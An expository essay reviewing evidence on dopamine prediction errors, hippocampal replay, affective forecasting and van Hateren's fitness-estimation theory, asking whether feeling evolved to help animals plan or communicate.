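With more trials, the value of the light approaches 10. The juice then produces no error, while the light produces an error of 9. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 − 10 = −10. If a sound regularly came before the light, the positive error at the light would raise the value of the sound too. The same errors can guide behaviour by strengthening whatever action came just before them.

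### Dopamine and the prediction error

Schultz and colleagues described recordings from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. Before the monkey had learned the task, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate at the time the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

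The neurons seemed to signal the errors in the table, which are the differences between the reward the monkey received and the reward it had predicted, including the reward's timing. Between 55 and 80 percent of the neurons responded to rewards in this way, and few responded to cues for unpleasant events.

Recordings alone could not show that the signal causes learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes later experiments that tested this. When researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats, the rats learned about a cue despite blocking, which would otherwise have prevented that learning. Inhibiting the neurons had the effect of a negative prediction error. Other teams have found the basic pattern in several species, though not in every neuron. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*,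 13 of 44 reward-responsive neurons in rats changed their firing significantly after an unexpected reward, and 7 did so when an expected reward failed to come.

The most direct challenge to the prediction-error theory came from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They proposed that when a reward arrives, the animal's brain looks back to work out which events precede rewards more often than chance would predict, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. The two theories make the same predictions for most of the classic experiments, so the team designed eleven tests for which the predictions differ, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice.

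In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the dopamine response should have been largest for the first drops, which were the most surprising. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so it is unlikely that they were only gradually learning to like the sugar. In another test, the team taught mice that sugar followed a tone after 3 seconds and then lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. The mice adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly, although the longer wait should have made the tone less valuable.

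Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defended temporal-difference learning with an experiment in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice to expect water 75 percent of the time after a smell. One group then received extra water without warning, and another received the same extra water after a different smell. In the first group, the extra water reduced both licking and the dopamine response to the original smell. In the second group, licking stayed the same and the dopamine response fell much less.

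The original smell preceded the same share of rewards in both groups, so a simple theory that looks back from each reward to what came before it predicts no difference. Temporal-difference learning can explain the result if the period between trials has its own value, which the table above fixed at 0. Unannounced water raises that value, so the smell is less of an improvement on what the mouse already expected. But this explanation depends on how the modeller divides time into states, and not every version of the method that Qian and colleagues tried could reproduce their data.

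*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* has since argued that mice may treat the two smells as partly interchangeable. Every drop of water would then still follow "a smell", which would protect the original association even if the mice learn by looking back. This is possible, but it adds an assumption that the experiment did not test.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as Jeong, taught mice that a short tone predicted sugar water. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed an average of 94 trials to learn this, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed 8.8. Both groups took about the same total time, so the extra trials did not help the first group learn sooner. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern. This result may be harder for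 temporal-difference learning to explain. One could reproduce it in the table by making α ten times larger when rewards are ten times rarer, but temporal-difference learning gives no reason for α to change this way. The backward-looking theory does, because it ties learning to the rate of rewards.

Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference account significantly or to abandon it. They also stress that dopamine neurons differ in what they do. Some take part in learning that involves no reward, and others, such as those that produce the threat signal in mice that back away from an unfamiliar object, do not appear to signal reward errors. The theories of experience could still be right, since both sides agree that animals learn which events lead to reward. The argument would be a bigger problem for a theory that identified pleasure with a dopamine prediction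 error.

### When estimates and fitness come apart

In both kinds of learning, an animal learns to get reward, but reward is not the same as fitness. Sugar is rewarding to a mouse because sweet things nourished its ancestors. If something is rewarding but not useful, learning will make the mouse worse at estimating how much an action improves its fitness.

Addictive drugs such as cocaine and amphetamine prolong the effect of dopamine on the neurons that receive it. Rats will also press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways through an electrode, and Schultz and colleagues note that they often prefer this to food and sex. According to one theory of addiction that Dudhabhate and Costa mention, drugs cause prediction errors that learning cannot cancel. When a monkey learns to expect juice, the error shrinks to zero. But if a drug always produced an error of at least +2, however well the animal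 predicted it, then with a learning rate of 0.5 the value of whatever preceded the drug would rise by at least 1 each time, without limit. Researchers still disagree about whether addiction works like this.

Inborn estimates can go wrong too. Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher will try to sit on an artificial egg far larger than its own. Biologists call this a supernormal stimulus, because it produces a stronger response than the natural one. Preferring larger eggs does no harm as long as no real egg is that large. Inborn estimates can also fail when the environment changes. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which is usually the sea on a dark beach but may be a street on a built-up coast.

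Even in ordinary foraging, animals can depart from the best strategy. In *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions*, mice chose how long to wait for rewards at a port. Getting one reward did not make another more or less likely, so the mice would have done best to leave a fixed time after arriving. Instead, they decided when to leave based on the time since their latest reward. This may be a sensible rule in the wild, where finding one seed often means there are more nearby.

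Natural selection can leave such errors in place because making better estimates has drawbacks. Suppose the mouse in the earlier example faces a predator risk of 0.05 on half of all nights and 0.10 on the others. If it cannot tell these nights apart, it should always hide, because hiding is worth 0.5 a night and feeding is worth an average of 0. If it can tell them apart, it should feed on the safer nights, gaining 1, and hide on the others, gaining 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Better senses are therefore worth 0.25 a night. If growing and running them reduces the mouse's gain by more than that, selection will favour a mouse that cannot tell the nights apart.

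Van Hateren's computer simulations give some support to the idea that a rough estimate can be good enough, although they model an organism's estimate of its own overall fitness, which serves a different purpose from estimates of single actions. Simulated organisms that mutated more when their estimated fitness was low drove competitors with a fixed mutation rate to extinction over many generations. The results were similar when the estimates were somewhat inaccurate. The simulations do not show how inaccurate an estimate of an action's value can be and still be useful.

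Selection also has little effect on errors that rarely arise. Street lights and purified cocaine are very recent, and the tendencies they make harmful may have been beneficial, or at least harmless, for millions of years.

### The same steps without feeling

Every step described so far can be stated without mentioning feeling, and a computer can carry it out. A few lines of code would reproduce the table of errors. Programmers have used temporal-difference learning to train software to play backgammon at master level, and nothing in the method refers to what winning feels like. Schultz and colleagues define reward by its effects, such as making an animal approach something or repeat an action.

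Adding an internal model does not change this. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) points out that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in the sense the good regulator theorem requires, but nobody concludes that it is conscious. Feldman accepts that his own account has a similar gap. An animal obviously benefits from distinguishing its own movements from events around it, but that does not explain why people experience a stable world when they move their eyes.

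Animals may still need feeling to do work that a computer does without it, but if they do, feeling must improve some step of that work. Feldman thinks the most promising candidate is the simulation of actions the animal has not yet taken.

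## Feeling the outcomes of imagined actions

A simulation gives an animal a prediction of what would follow from an action, but the animal still has to judge whether that outcome would be good for it. Feldman argues that animals do this by feeling, and that this helped to make experience a stable trait. The argument has four steps:

1. Birds and mammals simulate possible futures when they plan.
2. A simulated future is useful only if the animal can evaluate it.
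3. The only known way to evaluate it is by how it would feel.
4. Mammals already had feelings, so natural selection favoured animals that used them in planning.

Suppose a rat has found food in the left arm of a maze and received a shock in the right arm. If it can imagine both arms, and feel some of the pleasure of the food and the fear of the shock, it can go left without needing a second shock. A reflex would help only once the next shock had begun. Feldman calls this advantage "detachment", because imagination lets an animal evaluate events that are not happening.

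The idea of trying out actions internally goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. It could then compare alternatives and react to situations before they arose. Research on movement has since made this idea more precise. A tennis player's eyes provide late and noisy information about the ball, so the brain needs a "forward model" to predict where the ball is going, and it corrects the prediction as new information arrives. An "inverse model" works from a desired result, such as a winning shot, to the swing that would produce it.

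None of this gives feeling a role. Feldman credits Craik with realizing that animals evaluate outcomes by how they would feel, but in the passage Feldman quotes, Craik says only that the organism can conclude which alternative is best. The link to feeling comes from a chapter by Adam Bulley, Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf, who call anticipating our feelings "a common way to evaluate outcomes". Feldman instead calls experience "the only known way" to evaluate the "subjective valence" of a plan. If subjective valence means how the plan feels, this is true by definition. For the argument to work, a much stronger claim must be true, that an animal cannot judge a plan well enough without feeling anything.

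### What rats replay

Feldman's evidence that animals simulate comes mainly from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Many of its neurons are "place cells", which each fire mostly when the animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs down a corridor, its place cells fire one after another. When the rat later pauses or sleeps, the same cells often fire in sequence again, but many times faster. Neuroscientists call this replay. Replay usually accompanies "ripples", bursts of electrical activity at 150 to 250 cycles a second. Researchers can work out which path a replay depicts by recording many place cells at once.

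Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, trained four rats to look for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. On each trial, a rat first had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well and could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and changed the next. The unpredictable well was different on each of the day's first 19 trials, so each of those trips home combined a new starting point with the remembered goal.

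The team recorded up to 250 neurons at a time and identified 2,028 replays, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and depicted paths from 40 centimetres to 2 metres long. When a rat was away from the home well, its replays ended there more often than at any other well. Time spent at the home well could not explain this, because the rats had spent longer in some places they seldom replayed. The replayed paths also matched where the rat went next better than where it had come from, even in the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the replays tended to match that path.

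The match was far from perfect. Pfeiffer's later review, *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, describes some rats that reached the replayed destination by a different route, others that started along the replayed path and then left it, and a few whose paths never overlapped with it.

Rats can also replay a path they then avoid. Feldman describes an experiment from *Hippocampal awake replay in fear memory retrieval* (Wu, Haggerty and colleagues, 2017) in which rats explored a straight track and then received a pair of mild shocks at one end. Afterwards, the rats would walk towards the shock zone, stop, and turn round before entering it. In the pause just before they turned, their place cells replayed the path into the zone.

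Place cells indicate where a path leads but not how bad it would be to arrive there, so their activity alone doesn't show that the rat imagined going on, felt afraid and changed its mind. Feldman mentions the possibility that replay reactivates a record of the shock's valence in the amygdala. Even if it does, the record might influence the rat without producing fear.

Place cells also fire in sequence while a rat is moving, in time with a slower rhythm called theta, at roughly eight cycles a second. Wang, Foster and Pfeiffer (2020) analysed more than 100,000 theta cycles. Some contained two separate sequences, one running ahead of the rat and one running back along its path. The forward sequences appeared to depend on signals from CA3, a region within the hippocampus, and the reverse ones on signals from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area. At a fork in a maze, cells for the left and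 right arms can fire on alternate cycles, so the brain can represent both options within a quarter of a second. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* describes growing evidence that a rat's hippocampus regularly represents alternatives to what the animal is experiencing. This evidence is good support for the first step of Feldman's argument, as long as "simulate" does not already mean "consciously imagine".

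### Whether replay guides the next choice

In Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment, the rat was usually about to visit the home well, but it had also repeatedly found chocolate there. Replays of the well could therefore have been plans or memories. In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) designed a task to separate the two.

Four rats learned a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward at any time. After a rat had collected between 4 and 15 rewards there, the reward moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to find it again. Before each choice, the rat had to keep its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to plan. Depending on the rat, 35 to 47 percent of ripples contained a replay of a part of the maze the rat was not in.

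Replaying an arm made the rat neither more likely to visit it nor, after a bad experience, less likely, although one of these effects would be expected if the replays were plans. The rats mostly replayed arms they had not visited recently and arms that had reliably given a reward, even after the rewards stopped. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay helps to store and maintain memories and does not directly guide the next choice.

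Gillespie and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they searched for bursts of neural firing, whether or not there was a ripple. Searching only for ripples could miss some replays, since Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that rats can replay paths without them. A more serious limitation is that Gillespie and colleagues' rats knew the maze well and only had to remember which arm to enter. The rats in the open arena had to work out a new route, and replay may matter more for that harder problem.

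Other results are mixed. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, rats chose between arms that could give a shock and safe arms, and almost all their replays happened at reward sites between trials. Only two of the four rats had any replays just before a choice. One of them twice replayed a path up a shock arm and then took the safe arm. The other twice replayed a shock arm followed by a safe one, which looks like deliberation, but the experimenters had left it no choice on those trials. By contrast, *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* reports that what rats replayed while consuming a reward predicted their future choices.

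Replay may well support both planning and preserving memories, at different times. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past, much as the rats did in the eight-arm maze.

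Replay could also help with planning without affecting the next choice. Loren Frank, the senior researcher on the eight-arm experiment, suggests in Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021) that replay updates an internal map for later use. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* supports this with recordings from another task with a home well, in which replay changed where place cells fired. *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes the similar idea that replay trains the brain's model of the world so that the animal makes better choices in future.

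This would make simulation useful, but it would change Feldman's argument. A rat that had already updated its map could follow the stored values when it came to a fork, without imagining an outcome or feeling anything about it. Feeling could only contribute earlier, while the rat was updating the map.

### Predicted feelings in people

Unlike rats, people can say what they feel when they think about the future. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings "affective forecasting". For example, someone might turn down a job because they expect to hate the commute. According to Feldman, the central idea of this research is that the feelings people get from simulating possible futures are essential for planning.

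Feldman also cites work by Leaf Van Boven, Eugene Caruso and colleagues, who found that people feel more intense emotions when they anticipate an experience than when they look back on one, whether the past experience was real or hypothetical. We would expect this if feelings help people choose, since people can still change the future. But the future is also less certain than the past, and uncertainty might strengthen emotions even when there is nothing to decide.

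Affective forecasting is weaker evidence for Feldman's argument than it seems, because the argument requires the simulation itself to produce a feeling, and people can predict a feeling without having it. For example, someone can know that a dental operation will hurt, and schedule it for a quiet week, without feeling any pain or dread as they do so.

Forecasts can also be badly wrong. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in 1998 that young academics expected that being denied tenure would make them less happy for several years, but academics who had been denied it were about as happy as those who had received it. Forecasts with such errors can still be useful, because people who exaggerate how good or bad every outcome will feel may rank the outcomes correctly.

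The somatic marker hypothesis, which the neurologist Antonio Damasio developed in the 1990s, comes closer to what Feldman needs. According to Damasio, bodily reactions such as a racing heart become associated with the situations that caused them. When a person later considers a similar option, the body partly repeats the reaction, or the brain acts as if it had. This steers the person towards or away from the option.

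Damasio's group tested this with the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but impose large losses, so a player loses $250 overall for every ten cards drawn from them. The other two pay $50 a card but impose smaller losses, so a player gains $250 for every ten cards.

In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) measured tiny changes in sweating before each draw and regularly asked the players what they thought was going on. Before they could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, the ten healthy players began to avoid them and to sweat more when about to draw from them. Six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, never developed this sweating response and kept choosing the bad decks, even though some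 eventually worked out which decks were bad.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, suspected that these broad questions had missed much of what players knew. They asked players more detailed questions, such as how good each deck was and what they expected to win or lose from it. Players who chose well could almost always say which decks were better, and players reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. The original result is therefore poor evidence that bodily signals guide people's choices before they know which choices are better.

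The patients may instead have chosen badly because they had trouble reversing what they had learned, rather than trouble anticipating how a loss would feel. The bad decks start with wins, so players first learn to prefer them and then have to change their minds. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with the same kind of damage did as well as healthy people.

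Bodily signals could still help, since a player can know that a deck is bad and also sweat when reaching for it. But sweating can occur with or without a feeling of unease, and the task was not designed to distinguish the two cases. Even clear evidence that the signals improve people's choices would not show whether the feeling contributed anything.

### Planning without feeling

Computers routinely evaluate simulated outcomes. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them numerically, presumably without feeling anything about them.

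Researchers have also written programs that reproduce much of what rats do. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* describes one that generates sequences leading to a remembered goal, including along new routes, and uses them to navigate. In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, Diekmann and Cheng (2023) simulated the shock-zone experiment. Their simulated rat ran 30 laps of a 20-position track and then received a single shock in the zone, which covered two positions at one end. Because the program replays familiar places, its replays entered the shock zone, and it learned from them to avoid the zone.

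Temporal-difference learning, the method behind the earlier example of the light and the juice, can show why such replays are useful. Suppose that stepping into the shock zone is worth −1, that the discount factor is 0.9 and that, for simplicity, each update corrects the whole error. The new value of a place is then the reward for the next step plus 0.9 times the current value of the next place. If every place starts at 0, the effect of one replay depends on its direction:

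| Distance from the shock zone | Value after one replay towards the zone | Value after one replay away from the zone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × −0.9 = −0.81 |
| 2 steps | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 |
| 1 step | −1 | −1 |

The program represents the shock only as a number. A replay towards the zone updates the farthest place first, before the places nearer the zone have bad values. A replay that starts at the zone and runs backwards carries the bad value all the way back in one pass. If turning round is worth 0, the simulated rat will now turn round three steps from the zone. This may be one reason why real rats replay paths in reverse.

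Feldman could reply that a programmer decides in advance what counts as good or bad for a program, whereas an animal meets new combinations, such as an unfamiliar fruit that smells slightly of fox. The animal's brain already reacts to tastes, smells and injuries as they occur. If imagining the fruit sets off some of the same reactions, the animal can evaluate it without having to evolve a second system. Animals might then depend on feeling to plan even though machines do not, as in the earlier comparison with DNA.

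This is a plausible reason for evolution to have reused the brain's existing reactions, but it does not show that the reactions have to be felt. Replay in rats gives little reason to think they do. A typical replay lasts about a tenth of a second, and many occur during sleep. According to *Human hippocampal ripples tune cortical responses based on predicted uncertainty*, researchers view ripples as a "preconscious mechanism" for exploring an organism's options. If that is right, much of the best evidence for simulation in animals may come from simulations they do not experience. Feldman's argument would then apply mainly to slower, deliberate planning, for which there is much less evidence from rats.

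### Feelings that came before planning

The argument explains how experience could have become useful for planning, but not how it began, because its fourth step assumes that mammals already had feelings. Like the use of feathers in flight, the use of feeling in planning would be an exaptation.

Birds and mammals descend from early amniotes, the first vertebrates to reproduce on land. Feldman proposes that in their brains a central system for valence replaced many separate reflexes, which made richer internal models possible. But such a system is a source of feeling only if valence has to be felt, which is disputed.

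People with hippocampal damage provide some evidence that experience does not depend on this kind of planning. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* notes that patients with amnesia from such damage have difficulty imagining future scenarios. They can still taste food and feel pain. This fits the order in Feldman's fourth step, with feeling first and planning later, but it poses a problem for Feldman's suggestion that simulation is the basis of experience. Feldman could answer that the patients keep other kinds of simulation, such as the forward models that control movement. However, "simulation" would then be so broad that it also covers much of what brains do unconsciously.

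Explaining why a trait lasted is still worthwhile, and Feldman does not claim to have solved the mind-body problem. But if feelings existed before animals could plan, either something else maintained them or they persisted without any benefit. Whatever maintained them then might still do so today. Showing that planning preserves experience would require evidence that mammals would have lost experience if they could not plan.

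### The mapping from body to experience

Feldman assumes that a function he calls Chi maps bodily activity to experience, though nobody can yet explain how. One of his examples comes from the neuroscientist Atsushi Iriki, whose team trained monkeys to pull in distant food with a rake. Neurons that had responded to things near the hand began to respond to things along the whole length of the rake, but only when the monkeys used the rake, not when they merely held it. Feldman proposes that the monkey's brain builds a forward model of the rake, and that Chi then causes the monkey to experience the rake as part of its body. The recordings fit the idea of a forward model, but Feldman acknowledges that they do not show whether the monkey experiences anything.

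An evolutionary argument can rely on an unexplained mapping, as Darwin relied on the resemblance between offspring and their parents without knowing how heredity works. The problem is that Feldman rules out any causal effect of the mind on the body, partly because the body influences the mind so massively, and partly because he thinks it unscientific to attribute effects to a mind without substance. If a rat's fear of an imagined shock cannot affect its body, the fear cannot make the rat turn round, and selection would not favour it.

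Feldman's first reason is weak because a strong influence in one direction does not exclude an influence in the other. For example, a heater warms a room, and the room's temperature switches the heater on and off. His second reason counts only against a mind separate from the body. The best fix is to say, as many physicalists would, that the fear is the neural activity that evaluates the imagined shock. Feldman's view allows this, since he sees no reason to assume a non-material force behind experience.

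However, the repair conflicts with another of Feldman's views, that some everyday experiences are inconsistent with every known or proposed theory of neural computation. For example, separate areas of the brain process colour and motion, yet a person watching a red ball roll past sees a single moving object. If no neural theory could account for this, it would be hard to maintain that the experience is any known kind of neural activity. But the example does not rule out a neural explanation, because the brain could register that the colour and the motion belong to the same ball without bringing them together in one place.

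If feelings are neural activity, researchers can partly test the third step of Feldman's argument. It implies that imagining food or a shock activates some of the same circuits that make real food pleasant and real shocks painful, and that animals plan worse when those circuits cannot respond. Even if experiments confirmed both predictions, a sceptic could say that the circuits evaluate the imagined outcomes but that nobody has explained why their activity feels like anything.

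## Estimating one's own fitness and communicating the estimate

Feldman's argument assumes that animals had feelings before they could plan. Van Hateren (2018) tries to explain why feelings exist at all. The theory, later published in a journal as *A theory of consciousness* (2019), starts with an organism's estimate of its own fitness. Animals that cooperate benefit from communicating parts of this estimate to each other. To do so, their brains have to run the estimating process backwards, and van Hateren proposes that experience comes from this reversal.

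Unlike Feldman's actionability, van Hateren's "self-estimated fitness" is one overall measure of how well the organism is doing, and it controls only how much the organism changes.

### An estimate that controls variability

Van Hateren describes fitness and the organism's estimate of it with two short formulas:

f = Fw

x = Xu

Here w is everything in the world that affects the organism's fitness, including its own body, and F is the process by which w produces the fitness f. Van Hateren treats fitness as an expected rate of reproduction at each moment, so it falls during a famine, recovers when food returns and drops to zero at death. The organism can detect only a small part of w, through its senses and inside its body. This part is u, and X is the internal process that turns u into the fitness estimate x.

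In *A mechanism that realizes strong emergence* (2021), van Hateren compares F to the weather and X to a computer simulation of the weather. If f is the temperature in a certain town, x is the temperature the simulation gives for that town. The two can agree closely even though a computer is nothing like an atmosphere. Unlike the simulated temperature, an organism's x need not exist as a single number anywhere. Van Hateren assumes it is spread across the organism's physiology and nervous system.

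The estimate can be wrong because it leaves out something important, measures something badly or includes something irrelevant, as van Hateren (2015) describes in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents*. For example, a mouse might treat a harmless smell as a sign of danger because the smell usually accompanies a dangerous one and the mouse can't easily tell them apart.

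The organism varies its behaviour more when x is low than when x is high, but the direction of the change is random in both cases. A mouse that is safe and well fed has little reason to alter its habits, though small changes may lead to something better. A starving mouse has more to gain from trying new places, foods and times of day, even if it cannot tell which will help. Van Hateren's mechanism covers only changes whose effects an organism cannot foresee. If the mouse knows where to find food, it should go there instead of varying its behaviour at random.

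Van Hateren explains how random changes could help by comparing them to the spread of ink through water that is warm in some places and cold in others. The particles leave the warm places faster and so gather in the cold ones, although nothing pulls them there.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose an organism can take either a good form or a poor one, where a form could be an inherited type or a habit. At each step it has a 0.1 chance of leaving the good form for the poor one, and a 0.5 chance of leaving the poor form for the good one. In the long run it must leave the good form as often as it enters it. If g is the share of its time that it spends in the good form, then:

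0.1 × g = 0.5 × (1 − g)

g = 0.5 / 0.6 = 5/6

If the two chances were equal, g would be 1/2, however often the organism changed. The organism reaches the good form only by chance, but it stays there longer.

This works only if the estimate is reasonably accurate. Suppose that at each step there is some chance that the organism mistakes one form for the other. With a 20 percent chance of error, it leaves the good form with a probability of (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.18. To see what this does to fitness, let the good form have a fitness of 1.6 and the poor form a fitness of 0.4:

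| Chance that the estimate is wrong | Chance of leaving the good form | Chance of leaving the poor form | Share of time in the good form | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 83% | 1.40 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 77% | 1.32 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% | 1.24 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% | 1.00 |

An estimate that is wrong half the time is worthless, but every improvement in accuracy raises average fitness. Selection should therefore favour better estimates as long as they do not require too many resources.

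In this example, leaving the poor form always leads to the good one, but in reality most random changes make things worse. Suppose instead that there are nine poor forms and one good one, and that an organism leaving any form moves to one of the other nine at random. With an accurate estimate, it would spend about 36 percent of its time in the good form, compared with 10 percent if it left every form at the same rate. It would still be in a poor form most of the time, but van Hateren argues that such an inefficient search can be worthwhile because a lineage that finds a good form can grow exponentially.

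Some cells do something like this, mutating more when they lack nutrients or encounter toxins. But a cell can react to stress without estimating its overall fitness, and van Hateren acknowledges that nobody has yet identified the process X in any organism.

### What the simulations tested

Van Hateren's simulations, in which organisms with a variable mutation rate outcompeted those with a fixed one, used a very simple world. Each organism's heredity was a single number, h. The environment favoured some other number, E, which drifted unpredictably, sometimes slowly and sometimes fast. An organism's fitness was highest when h matched E, and it fell as the population became crowded. In the population that used estimates, the typical size of a mutation depended on x:

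mutation size = 2.0 × 1.8 / (x + 0.1)

An organism with an estimated fitness of 1.7 had mutations of size 2, while one with an estimated fitness of 0.3 had mutations of size 9.

Van Hateren ran 100 competitions between the population that used estimates and populations whose mutation size was fixed at values from 0.5 to 3.5, including 2, which was close to the best fixed value for that environment. The population that used estimates did better every time. It also did better in two further sets of 100 competitions, one in which organisms could change their behaviour within their lifetimes and one in which they first tried out behaviours in an internal simulation.

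Another simulation showed that varying the mutation size can move a population towards a feature that does not increase fitness. Van Hateren gave every fourth value of h a small mutation size and all the others a large one, and the population became concentrated at the values with the small size. The mechanism moves a population towards whatever makes x high, and only natural selection keeps x in line with fitness.

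The competitions favored the estimating population in some ways. Van Hateren set the estimate equal to true fitness in the main runs and tested only modest errors, such as a 10 percent change to a term in the fitness formula. Estimating also used no resources.

A bigger limitation is that the simulations do not compare random change with learning. They show only that random change works better when its size depends on fitness. The organisms were assumed to estimate their fitness by detecting both h and E, and an organism that knows both numbers also knows which way to change. An organism that moved h towards E would presumably have beaten one that changed at random. Van Hateren could answer that organisms often cannot tell which direction is better. Only experiments could show how much of an animal's behaviour changes under such conditions.

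### Why communicating the estimate requires an inverse

An animal's estimate of its fitness has many components, such as how hungry it is and how much danger it is in. Communicating them can make another animal's estimate more accurate. Suppose a mother's signals reduce her offspring's chance of error from 20 to 10 percent. According to the table, the offspring's average fitness then rises from 1.24 to 1.32. An animal's "inclusive fitness" also counts its effects on its relatives, and in the usual calculation a benefit to an offspring counts half. The mother therefore gains 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, and selection favours signalling if it reduces her own fitness by less than that. Van Hateren assumes the partners cooperate, since strangers may gain by misleading each other.

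The mother cannot copy her estimate into her offspring's brain. She can only give a signal, which the offspring's brain processes with its own estimator. Suppose both brains' danger estimators double their input, so a sign of danger of strength 5 produces an estimate of 10. If the mother's estimate is 10 and she gives a call of strength 10, her offspring's estimate will be 20. To pass on an estimate of 10, she has to reverse the doubling and call at strength 5.

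If S is the estimator and c is the component to communicate, the right signal is S⁻¹c, where S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. The partner's estimator turns this signal back into c only if the two estimators are similar. If the offspring's estimator tripled its input, the call would produce an estimate of 15. Van Hateren expects similar estimators in animals with similar brains and lives. For instance, people who share a culture have roughly the same associations with red, such as strawberries and traffic lights.

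The brain would not need a separate set of circuits for the inverse. Engineers have long known that a feedback loop can invert a process if it amplifies errors strongly enough. The loop passes a trial signal, y, through the estimator and compares the result with c. It then multiplies the difference by a large number, the gain G, and uses the product as the signal:

y = G(c − Sy)

Solving this for y gives:

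y = Gc / (1 + GS)

With S = 2, c = 10 and a gain of 100, y is 1000/201, or 4.975, while the exact answer is 5. A gain of 10 would give only 4.76, and a gain of 1,000 would give 4.9975. The loop also adjusts when learning changes the estimator. If the estimator went from doubling to quadrupling, the same loop with a gain of 100 would produce 2.494, close to the new exact answer of 2.5.

A high-gain loop can become unstable if signals take time to travel around it. If the signal started at 0 and jumped to the amplified error at each step, it would go to 1,000 and then to −199,000. To keep the loop stable despite the delay, the brain would have to adjust the signal gradually, in small enough steps. Another complication is that a real estimator combines many inputs, so it has no unique inverse. A shadow overhead and the smell of a fox may produce the same estimate of danger. Communication needs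 only one signal that works, but something has to determine which one the loop settles on.

### Two stages in one loop

Van Hateren suggests that in mammals the inversion happens in the loop between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The thalamus passes signals from most of the senses to the cortex, and the cortex sends many connections back.

According to the theory, this loop alternates between two stages. In the first, which is unconscious, it produces components of the fitness estimate with help from the upper brainstem and the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. In the second, which is conscious, it inverts those components. The feedback method has to run signals through the estimator to invert it, so one set of circuits could do both jobs, but not at the same time. Van Hateren thinks the loop in primates switches roughly ten times a second.

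Much of our experience has nothing to do with communication, such as when a hiker sees a mountain lake while alone. To explain such cases, *Solutions to some philosophical problems of consciousness* (van Hateren, 2021) proposes that the brain can also send the inverted components to itself. They become new input for the first stage, which produces new components for the second stage to invert, and the cycle repeats. A sight or a sound can start this internal cycle.

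This extension lets the theory cover far more of our experience, but it weakens the reason for the inversion. A mother has to invert her estimate because her offspring has no access to it. Her own brain already has the estimate, so inverting a component and running the result through the same estimator just returns the original component. The internal cycle might help with rehearsing communication or combining one component with others, but the theory needs evidence that the cycle does something a brain could not do more directly.

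The theory predicts, among other things, that disrupting only the second stage should remove experience while leaving the unconscious estimates intact. This would be the most informative prediction to test, but researchers would first have to find the two stages and disrupt one without the other. The result would also be hard to interpret. If the second stage prepares information for communication, disrupting it should stop people from reporting what they feel, whether or not they still feel anything. It would be better to ask them once the disruption ends. If they remembered having felt pain during it, that would be strong evidence against the theory. But remembering nothing wouldn't show that they had felt nothing, because the disruption might have prevented them from forming a memory.

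Van Hateren also expects the switching to become synchronized in animals communicating with each other. Finding this would be weaker support, because a mother and infant looking at each other see, hear and do related things at the same moments, which could synchronize their brain activity even if neither brain inverted anything. The synchrony would support the theory only if it involved the switch between the two stages.

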